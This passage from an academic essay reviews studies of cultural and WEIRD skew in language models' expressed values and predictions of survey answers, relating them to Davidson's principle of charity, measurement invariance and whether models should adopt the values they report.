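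A model's country of origin also seems to matter little in a much larger sample of models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents on ten broad values, such as tradition, power and self-direction. American and Chinese models clustered together, away from every national group. The two most different nations were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest nation. "Western" may therefore describe the direction in which models lean better than their actual position. GPT-4o could appear close to Finland on the cultural map partly because the map keeps only two dimensions.

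Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to the way developers train models to be stable and controllable. Overlapping training text could also produce it, so we need to compare the same model before and after that later training to tell the two causes apart.

### Before and after assistant training

Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier work by Rozado, which found that most chat models leaned left on political tests, while the versions without assistant training were fairly neutral. But a model that answers almost at random also looks neutral, so this does not show that those versions held balanced views.

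In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of training. Ziaei gave the model a description of about 60 words for each of a set of World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries, covering their age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook, and had it predict their answers to six questions. Ziaei measured how often the predictions were right and calculated the same kind of spread ratio as Eriksson and colleagues (where 1 matches the survey), but across people within a country rather than across societies. The last row of the table is the third-row version after Ziaei trained it further on survey answers.

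| Stage of training | Correct answers | Spread ratio, WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Example answers added | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Choices between better and worse answers added | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tasks with checkable answers added | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey answers added | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The gap between WEIRD and other countries opened when the model learned from example answers, before it learned from preferences between answers. The gap also appeared in all the other assistant models Ziaei tested except the small Qwen models.

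This does not mean that the text-only model understood Nigerians as well as Germans. It did worse than ignoring the descriptions and always giving the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6% of the time. Much of the variety in its answers was probably noise, which would be the same for every country. Later training may have removed that noise and exposed how little the model could use to tell one Nigerian from another.

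One of the six questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o and the survey-trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the Kenyan average was 3.44. This could be projection of a standard that developers trained into the models, but a model that always picked the likeliest answer would have done the same, because 1 is also the most common answer worldwide. When Ziaei instead had GPT-4o estimate what share of people would give each answer, and drew answers from those shares, the answers varied, so GPT-4o could evidently report disagreement that did not show in its single answers.

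Assistant training pushes models in different cultural directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether open models favor a culture's norms or an individual's preferences. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, moved Llama strongly and Qwen slightly toward personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms. The effect presumably depends on the examples and raters each developer uses. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that raters taught Qwen to avoid saying that God is unimportant, but they did not check this against an earlier version of Qwen.

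### Training on survey answers

If later training can add a skew, more training might remove it. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, here people's answers to surveys. It works well within one country. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) trained four open models on American polls. The models' errors in predicting how groups of Americans would answer were 32–46% smaller than those of the best alternative methods on topics left out of the training, and 39–42% smaller on a different survey.

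The results are worse across countries. Ziaei trained the Llama-based model on 15 questions and tested it on the other six. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, so some of what it learned carried over to new questions. All twelve countries were in the training data, so the result does not show whether the method would help with a new country.

The survey-trained model became more accurate partly by predicting more similar answers for different people. As with the gambles, the best single guess about anyone is the most common answer, so the predictions leave out people with other views. For Nigeria, the model was right 60.9% of the time but kept only 11% of the real spread. Some loss is unavoidable, since a short description can't fully determine a person's opinions. But Ziaei calculated that even an ideal predictor with the same descriptions would keep about 31% on average. The model fell below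 that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it was losing differences that the descriptions did reveal.

Ziaei tried to restore the variety by passing 5% of the prompts to a smaller model that had no survey training. This raised the spread ratio for Nigeria from 0.13 to 0.36 on held-out data. Since the smaller model was right only 39% of the time, some of the added variety was probably error.

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's error for one country while increasing it for another. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on the answers of the five groups it represented worst, all of them American, using only questions unrelated to religion. They then tested it on the question about God. Its error fell by 16.8% on average for those five groups and by 10.4% for Slovaks, but rose by 50.2% for the Chinese. After the training, the five groups it represented worst were all groups of older Chinese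 people.

Bielik seems to have learned to give higher numbers for every population, which makes it more accurate for religious populations and less accurate for secular ones. When the researchers trained Qwen on its five worst Chinese groups, its average error for those groups rose by 13.9%, though this could be due to chance. One test question and three countries are too few to show how common such side effects are, but they show that an average can hide them, because neither model became significantly worse over all the groups outside the training data.

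### The language of the prompt

A model that learned Arabic from people who speak it might express their values when prompted in Arabic. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models in eight languages, 100 times in each. The answers varied considerably with the language, and Aksoy concludes that the models do not simply impose English moral norms on other languages.

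That shows only that a model doesn't give the same answers in every language. The answers could still be wrong. Aksoy compared them with the answers of 100 people for each of six languages, and found that the models came closest to people in English and were further off in Arabic and Japanese.

Aksoy also compared four languages classed as WEIRD (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. All four models scored higher on purity in the WEIRD languages, even though Egyptians care far more about purity than New Zealanders do. This result is hard to interpret because the grouping counts Russian as WEIRD and puts Arabic with Japanese, although Japanese people score low on purity.

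Vicario and colleagues tested whether the variation between languages reproduces the real differences between nations. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how justifiable 13 kinds of behaviour are, from 1 to 10, in the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country. They weighted the answers by the number of people interviewed in each language, then calculated the distance between every pair of countries in the model's answers and in people's answers. WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in people's, while distances within each of the two groups tended to be slightly larger. The gap between the groups shrank mainly because of homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, on which the model's answers in every language clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries.

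We would expect this pattern if the model carried its default values into every language. But the prompts named no country, so the model was not estimating what anyone else believes. The study therefore shows that translation does not remove the skew in the values a model expresses, but not that the model projects those values onto other people. The paper also contradicts itself on the direction of the errors. One passage says the model is more restrictive about these topics than people outside the West. That can't be right if its answers fall in the WEIRD range, since the surveys show more acceptance in WEIRD countries.

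The model's default was not permissive in general, either. Its answers on fare dodging, tax cheating and bribery were almost equally strict in every language, and stricter than those of most populations. This fits the everyday norms study, in which other models were strict about manners.

A language is also a poor substitute for a country. Vicario and colleagues' method necessarily gives Morocco and Iraq the same scores, because interviews in both were entirely in Arabic. Prompting in Arabic did not help Eriksson and colleagues' models distinguish Algerians from Saudis. A text's content may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe work by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one fine-tuned on Japanese text with Western norms.

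### Naming a country

A user can also tell the model which country is relevant. This requires no training, and it tests whether the model already has knowledge that it doesn't use by default. Tao and colleagues found that naming the country reduced the skew for most countries but made GPT-4o much worse on Finland.

How the prompt mentions the country makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers in the country, and compared it with the distance for the model's ordinary English answer:

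improvement = distance of the ordinary English answer − distance of the new answer

The ordinary answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away on average. The table shows the improvement from each kind of local-language prompt.

| Model | No country named | User says "I am from…" | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
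| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language barely improved the match or made it worse. Asking for a prediction helped most for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. GPT-5.4 evidently has more information about other countries than it uses when a person just says where they are from. Leaving it out may be reasonable, since someone who mentions being Kenyan has not asked for the average Kenyan's opinion.

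Even the best prompts removed only about a fifth of the distance. That figure understates the improvement, because each model gave a single answer and no single answer can match a divided population. If half of a country chooses one end of a scale and half the other, the best possible answer is still 0.5 away. Gemini's result is less certain, because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

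The improvements were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for questions about religion. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where predicting moved Qwen's answers further from real opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than fine distinctions. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report, and predicted far too much trust for India.

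Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular regions: Jais on Arabic-speaking countries, YandexGPT on Russia and Airavata on India. None predicted answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais's predictions were further from real opinion than its ordinary English answers. All three are much smaller than the leading general models, so we can't tell from this comparison how regional text would affect a model of equal size.

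The researchers did not fit these prompts to survey data, so they did not need to hold out questions or countries for testing. The models' training text may still have included published survey results.

### Personas built from survey answers

Instead of relying on what a model associates with a country, researchers can give it evidence about the people there. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, proceed in four steps:

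1. Draw real survey respondents from the country.
2. Turn each person's answers to the cultural map's ten questions into short descriptions, which together make up a persona.
3. Have a language model answer other questions as each persona, recording the probability it gives to every option.
4. Average the results over all the personas.

They tested twelve models on 35 questions left out of the personas, for ten countries, nine of them at the extremes of the cultural map. For most combinations of model and country, the personas gave smaller errors than prompts that named the country or described people by age, sex and education. The personas helped most for countries, such as Ghana, that ordinary prompts represent badly.

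Some of the new questions were similar to the old ones. For example, a persona that includes how important God is to someone makes it easier to predict how important religion is to them. More importantly, the method needs survey respondents from every country it represents, so it can't help in countries nobody has surveyed.

Even with personas, the models' answers varied less than people's. A common remedy is to flatten the probabilities by raising a setting called temperature, but this also pulls the average answer toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for that with

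new probability of option k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of option k, rₖ is its number on the scale, and T is the temperature. They choose β so that the average answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 75% and 10%, for an average of 3.89. Setting T to 2 lowers the average to 3.61. With the correction, the probabilities become about 3%, 7%, 14%, 51% and 25%, which restores the average to 3.89 and doubles the original variance from 0.44 to 0.89.

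The researchers chose T for each question using only the other questions, and the results matched the real variety of answers much more closely. The correction makes a simulated population vary by the right amount, but it can't identify which members hold the unusual views.

### Replacing projection with a stereotype

Naming a country may move a model away from its default values and toward a simplified image of that country. This helps if the default values were the source of the error, but the simplified image can also be wrong. Abels and colleagues found that when a country was named, Gemma 4 31B's answers moved only part of the way toward the country's real position on the map, which fits either projection or a lack of knowledge. The answers also varied much less than those of the country's people.

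The wording of the personas provides more direct evidence of stereotyping. If a description said only that someone opposes homosexuality, the model might also treat that person as conservative about everything else. Predictions improved when the descriptions discouraged such inferences. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same tendency when they compared Americans simulated by 28 models with a 2024 survey on 52 attitudes. The simulated people's attitudes were much more tightly linked to one another than real people's, and those links depended more on traits such as age or sex.

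A country label is more useful for predicting a person's values when people in that country agree. Almost all Chinese respondents accept the duty to care for one's parents, so a model that knows only that the engineer's parents are Chinese can make a good guess about their view. Australians split three ways, so even a model that knew Australian opinion perfectly would guess wrong for two Australians in three. Better national averages won't fix that, and it would be better for the model to say that Australians disagree than to guess confidently.

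The same label can also describe different people. The engineer may have Chinese parents, an Australian passport and friends who moved abroad for work. If her manager mentions only her family's origin, the model is likely to use the stereotype associated with that origin.

### Asking the person

Evidence about the individual reduces this problem, as in the formula for combining evidence with a prior mean. Abels and colleagues found that adding a person's nationality made a large difference when the model was given only traits such as age and education, but little difference when it had descriptions of the person's values.

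Interviews provide much more information. Park and colleagues (2024), whose work Ziaei describes, gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews and had them answer a long-running American survey as the interviewees would. The models matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would get about 68% right. Because the survey was American, the result doesn't show whether interviews would work as well where a model's prior assumptions are less suitable.

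Ziaei points out that two-hour interviews are too expensive for most international surveys. But the manager can ask the engineer why she turned down the job, and he doesn't need to predict a hundred survey answers.

Her reply would still need interpreting. If she says her parents need her, she could mean their welfare or her duty. A chatbot that the manager consults could suggest a follow-up question instead of guessing which she meant: would she take the job if her parents had excellent care and told her to go?

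## What the findings can show about interpretation by agreement

Philosophers who thought the principle of charity ethnocentric used to argue from invented interpreters and travellers' tales. They can now point to a real interpreter whose default values researchers can measure. Their argument might run as follows:

1. A language model's default answers resemble those of rich Western societies.
2. Its estimates of what people value are less accurate for societies far from those.
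3. The best explanation is that it understands other people by assuming they agree with it.
4. So interpretation by agreement projects the interpreter's culture onto others.

The first step has better support than the second, though most of it comes from questionnaires written for people. The evidence for the second step is mixed. Zewail and colleagues found the largest errors for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, but in Eriksson and colleagues' data the link between error and development mostly disappeared after adjustment.

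In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review evidence that such questionnaires work differently on models than on people. In one study they describe, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am usually quiet". Scores on the two kinds of item correlated at −.69 to −.82 among people but at +.61 to +.81 among models, which suggests that the models differed mainly in how readily they agreed with anything. In two other studies, the values a model expressed correlated at only about 0.3 or less with how it rated actions or behaved in a donation task. The assumptions a model applies to other people may therefore differ from its questionnaire answers, and researchers who compare its errors only with those answers could miss real projection.

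Didenko and colleagues' own test avoids agree-or-disagree questions by having models choose between two defensible actions. The ranking of models stayed fairly stable across topics, roles and two languages. But in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify which option raised the score, that option came second, so a model that preferred second options would also have kept a stable rank.

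### Prediction and charity

Training rewards a language model for predicting what a writer wrote, including opinions that most other writers reject, rather than for finding agreement. If an Egyptian blogger praises modesty and a Dutch one mocks it, a model that assumed they held the same values would predict at least one of them badly. Training therefore discourages the crudest form of charity, which is to assume that everyone holds the same values.

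The effects can still be similar, because a model with little information about a society may default to the average of mostly Western text, which is probably close to the model's own answer.

A defender of the argument could say this is enough. Davidson required an interpreter only to interpret in a way that fits charity, not to think about it. The argument also doesn't require a model to have a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a looser notion of belief and desire that would cover even a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another. In that sense, a model could have standards of its own.

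But an interpreter that relies on agreement can give similar estimates to one that relies on the average of the text it has read. The first should read Moroccans differently if its own values change, even when its evidence about them stays the same. The same change should make no difference to the second.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model to give opposite answers about filial duty, without giving them information about any country. Suppose one copy then answers 1.5 by default and the other 4.5. If they estimate the Moroccan average at 2 and 3, a third of the difference in their own answers has carried over into their estimates. The training might only have taught one copy to give higher numbers, as seems to have happened with the Polish model Bielik, so the researchers would need to reverse the scale on half the questions.

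An easier experiment would change only the instructions. Researchers would give the same model the same evidence about a group, such as a few interview answers, and ask it to predict the group's other answers in one of three ways:

- **Charity:** assume that these people are mostly right about what matters, by your own standards.
- **Humanity:** work out what you would value if you were in their circumstances.
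- **Neither:** predict their answers.

Suppose the model's default answer to a question is 8 out of 10, the group's true average is 2, and the model estimates 5 when told only to predict. If the charity instruction also gives 5 and the humanity instruction gives 3, ordinary prediction resembles charity. If the charity instruction gives 7, ordinary prediction relies on agreement less than charity would. Two methods can reach the same number on one question by chance, so the errors would have to match across many questions.

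The researchers should also vary the amount of evidence. Davidson's defenders expect the errors that charity introduces to disappear when an interpreter has plenty of evidence. They would be right if the three instructions gave different estimates after four interview answers but the same accurate estimates after forty.

Extra text can change a model's estimates for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. When Choi and colleagues added irrelevant reasoning to the supermarket story, GPT-4's false consensus effect rose from 8.3 to 19.5 points, and Llama 2's from 1 to 37. The experiment would therefore need an irrelevant fourth instruction of equal length. Researchers would also have to check that the model had followed the charity instruction, since it might only have written more kindly about the group.

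Researchers have previously given people with different values the same evidence to interpret. *Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen 2006) discusses surveys by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder about a character called Susan, who grew up religious, became an atheist at college and now thinks premarital sex is acceptable. She wants to sleep with her fiancé but feels guilty about it, and wishes she didn't feel guilty. Knobe and Roedder gave this story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. The Mormons, who thought abstaining was good, said that Susan valued it, while the people in the park, who thought it was neutral, did not.

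Knobe and Roedder suggested that the ordinary concept of valuing is partly moral, so people more readily say that someone "values" a thing when they themselves think it is good. Kauppinen argues that the principle of charity explains the result better. Susan's attitudes conflict, and each group fills in her background so that she makes sense by its own standards. The park-goers probably see her guilt as left over from childhood, while the Mormons see it as her real conviction and blame her new opinions on friends and professors. Kauppinen proposes to test this by asking readers what else they assume about a character. If he is right, those assumptions should correlate with the values they attribute to the character.

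Researchers could run the same test on the two copies of the model by giving each one Susan's story and asking whether she values abstaining, and then whether she finds a traditional wedding night romantic. On Kauppinen's account, an interpreter's values matter most when the evidence conflicts. If the copies also disagreed about a character whose attitudes were all consistent, they would be projecting more crudely than charity requires.

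### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

All the evidence for the second step assumes that surveys measure the same thing in every country, a property survey researchers call measurement invariance. This assumption can fail for questions about democracy. The World Values Survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is to them to live in a democratically governed country. According to *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, people in many autocracies strongly support democracy, but their idea of it mixes free elections with things such as military rule or government by religious authorities. Two people can therefore both answer 10 and want opposite things. If a model estimates 6 for one of these countries because people there care little for free elections, the estimate will look badly wrong even though it reflects something true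 about them.

Researchers usually test for invariance with a simple model of how people answer:

answer = a + b × attitude + chance

Here a is the answer someone with an attitude of zero would give, and b is how strongly the question reflects the attitude. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural:** the same questions go together in every country.
- **Metric:** b is also the same, so researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things.
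- **Scalar:** a is the same too, so they can compare countries' averages.

Suppose people in two countries feel equally strongly about obeying parents, with an attitude of 4, and b is 0.5 in both. In the first country, a is 1. In the second, a is 2 because the translated statement sounds milder and people agree with it more easily. Their average answers will be 3 and 4, although their values are the same. A model that estimates 3 for both countries will be one point too low for the second, even though it is right about what people there value.

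Such a model would still have failed to predict the survey, but invariance matters when researchers conclude from that failure that the model misread people's values. A lack of invariance could also produce the pattern in the critic's second step. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods's warning that the survey's value scales lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If the questions work worst in the societies furthest from the West, an interpreter that understood everyone's values perfectly could still seem to make its largest errors there.

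Better translation may not be enough. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the official versions of a political questionnaire in several languages. It notes that a difference between languages could come from the model, the translation or both, so it repeats the test with machine translations and paraphrases to see whether the differences persist. Researchers also can't easily do without surveys. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that records of natural speech or everyday decisions don't yet cover enough countries in a comparable form.

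Specialists disagree about how much failed tests matter. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) found that the political scientist Christian Welzel's widely used index of freedom-minded values is not invariant across countries. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues replied to such findings in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2023), arguing that many failures come from arithmetic. When almost everyone in a country chooses the end of a scale, as Chinese respondents do on caring for parents, their answers hardly vary, so they cannot be strongly related to answers on other questions. The test may then fail even if everybody understood the question the same way. Welzel and colleagues propose instead to judge a scale by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues answer in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative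 Research* (2022) that this check already assumes the scale is comparable, and that ignoring a failed test can seriously distort conclusions.

The doubts affect some findings less than others. Didenko and colleagues report that one part of Welzel's index, covering personal choice on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, is comparable across countries. GPT-4o-mini's WEIRD-like answers on these topics are therefore more reliable evidence of skew than most of the findings, though only of skew in the values the model expresses.

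### Shared concepts and shared values

A defender of Davidson can use these difficulties to answer the critic, by arguing that researchers can detect projection only if interpretation by agreement has already worked. To show that a model misread Moroccans on purity, researchers first had to understand the Moroccans. Whoever translated the questionnaire had to find Arabic expressions that people use in much the same circumstances as English speakers use theirs. Davidson would say that the translator could do this only because the two groups agree about a great deal.

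Tests of invariance resemble Davidson's method. He thought a sentence gets its meaning partly from its links to other sentences, and a test of configural invariance checks whether answers are linked in the same way in each country. If people link "democracy" with elections in one country and with military rule in another, an interpreter has to consider whether the two publics disagree about democracy or mean different things by the word.

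This reply is correct but limited. No survey could show that people understand one another without agreeing on anything, because nobody could then interpret the survey. In the everyday norms study, for example, the models' errors about differences between societies stood out against broad agreement about which behaviour is acceptable anywhere.

But the critic can answthat people can share a concept without sharing a value. A translator of "obedience to parents" must agree with Moroccans about what counts as obeying, but need not agree that obeying is a virtue. Kauppinen explains the Susan surveys in the same way. He holds that the Mormons and the park-goers both use "valuing" to mean something purely psychological, which is why they can disagree about whether Susan values abstaining. Davidson's reply therefore supports charity as a condition of understanding anyone, but not as a way to guess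 survey answers.

### Errors that interpreter and benchmark share

Agreement between a model and a benchmark is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Barry Stroud raised a similar problem for Davidson, who claimed that charity defeats scepticism because an interpreter must find a speaker mostly right about the world. Stroud objected that this guarantees only that the two agree. Both could still be wrong, like two brains in vats that share one hallucination and so find each other sensible.

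Davidson asked his readers to imagine an all-knowing interpreter who would also find that the speaker mostly agrees with them. Since the interpreter's beliefs are true, the speaker's would be mostly true as well. Kirk Ludwig and others replied that this assumes what Davidson had to prove. We could as easily imagine an interpreter who is wrong about everything and finds that the speaker agrees, in which case the speaker would be wrong about everything too.

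Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, thinks the objection misreads Davidson, whose method requires attributing true beliefs rather than beliefs the interpreter shares. Suppose a Portuguese speaker says "lá se vai um gato" whenever a cat goes by. The interpreter has to explain why cats cause her to say this. If he is wrong about what is going by, he will explain something that never happened, and his interpretation fails even if she agrees with it. Thorpe compares this to explaining yesterday's events, where we can only explain what we think happened but succeed only if it did happen.

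Thorpe adds that if agreement were enough, the all-knowing interpreter and the one who is wrong about everything would both interpret the speaker correctly, even though they would contradict each other about what she believes. The same problem arises for values, because by the same standard a Dutch interpreter could correctly conclude that the engineer rejects filial duty, and a Chinese interpreter could correctly conclude that she accepts it.

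For values, however, it is harder to say what corresponds to the cat. Someone who believes in objective values could say that the interpreter has to be right about what is good. Everyone else has to look at the engineer's life and ask what actually leads her to say she cannot leave her parents. Thorpe's argument also rules out only massive error about a speaker's surroundings, so an interpreter and a benchmark's designers could share a mistake about filial duty while being right about nearly everything else.

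Surveys offer some protection, because the answers come from the people in question, but survey designers decide what to ask. If a questionnaire leaves out something that matters a great deal in one society, a model that misses it can still get a perfect score.

Benchmarks that use other readers' judgements offer less protection. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of how people read values in social media posts, trained GPT-4o on posts whose readers largely agreed. People then agreed with the model's readings more than with those of a random other person (an average correlation of 0.29, against about 0.20). By this measure, the model did about as well as the average of eight or more readers. But the score measures agreement with readers rather than with the person who wrote the post, so it shows accuracy only if the readers are right. Suppose a writer's concern for authority is 2 on some scale,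 but all the readers rate it 4 because they mistake her politeness for deference. A model that correctly rates it 2 will score worse than one that repeats the readers' mistake.

Adding more readers of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Researchers could instead use readers from several cultures and check whether their errors differ, or ask the writer what she meant.

### Accurate reading and endorsement

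Even if a model reported everyone's values accurately, whether it should share those values or act on them would be a separate question. In Chalmers's example, an AI system may believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, or it may have the goal of refusing them loans. People who call for less Western models sometimes confuse representing values accurately with adopting them, and some of the tests don't distinguish the two either.

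Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* whether models further from WEIRD values are more likely to conflict with human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to five older models without naming a country, so the answers show values the models expressed, not values they attributed to anyone. Three models then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's resemblance to a country and that country being Western, and the share of the model's answers judged to violate each charter.

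| Model | Link with being Western | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | .25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | .23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | .14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | .11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That figure describes the comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did about as badly as Qwen. They also describe the trend as consistent across charters, but BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional ones. GPT-4 did best under every charter, perhaps only because it was the most capable model or had the most careful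 safety training.

The measurements are also too rough to reliably detect such small differences. The survey has about 290 items, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM amounts to roughly 11 answers. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, which were also among the models tested. They matched human judgements on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but a judge that never found a violation would have matched about 86% if violations were as rare in the sample as in the table.

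Some of the answers counted as violations describe abuses rather than endorse them. One question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM chose "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. The answer may be false, but a person who gives it may well be complaining about the abuse.

Other answers do express objectionable values. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. In the survey, people from less WEIRD countries were more likely to agree with such statements. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that making models more representative has a moral downside. Asked whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", compared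 with 23% of Tajiks. If developers adjusted a model's answers to match Tajik opinion, it would no longer condemn wife-beating outright. Someone can think this would be worse without believing that New Zealanders are better judges of everything.

A critic can reply that the standard favours the West from the start. Zhou and colleagues point out that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, but most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Among the regional charters, the African one gives more weight to collective rights, while the Asian and Arab ones give more weight to state sovereignty and local values. Applying any of these documents also takes judgement. Two of the researchers disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference, and Zhou and colleagues accept that it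 is often hard to tell a violation from a culturally specific view.

This objection weakens the claim that the test is neutral, but it does not show that the rights are only Western preferences. A principle can be right regardless of where it was first written down, and national averages hide the people who appeal to it. Nearly a quarter of Tajik respondents said wife-beating is never justified. A model that adopted the majority's view out of respect for Tajik culture would side against those respondents.

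Neither view gives a reason to misreport what people think. If a Kenyan man asks a chatbot whether he should always know where his wife is, it can accurately report how many Kenyans think he should and still advise him not to track her. He might call the advice Western, but he could not accuse the chatbot of misreading what other Kenyans think.

It may be difficult in practice to separate the values a model acts on from its reports about other people's values. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights principles into a model's training, which would affect the values it acts on. The same training could distort its reports about people who reject those principles. This may be one reason GPT-4o predicted that every respondent in Ziaei's study would condemn wife-beating outright. Developers who train a model to respect rights would have to test separately whether it can still identify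 people who reject them.
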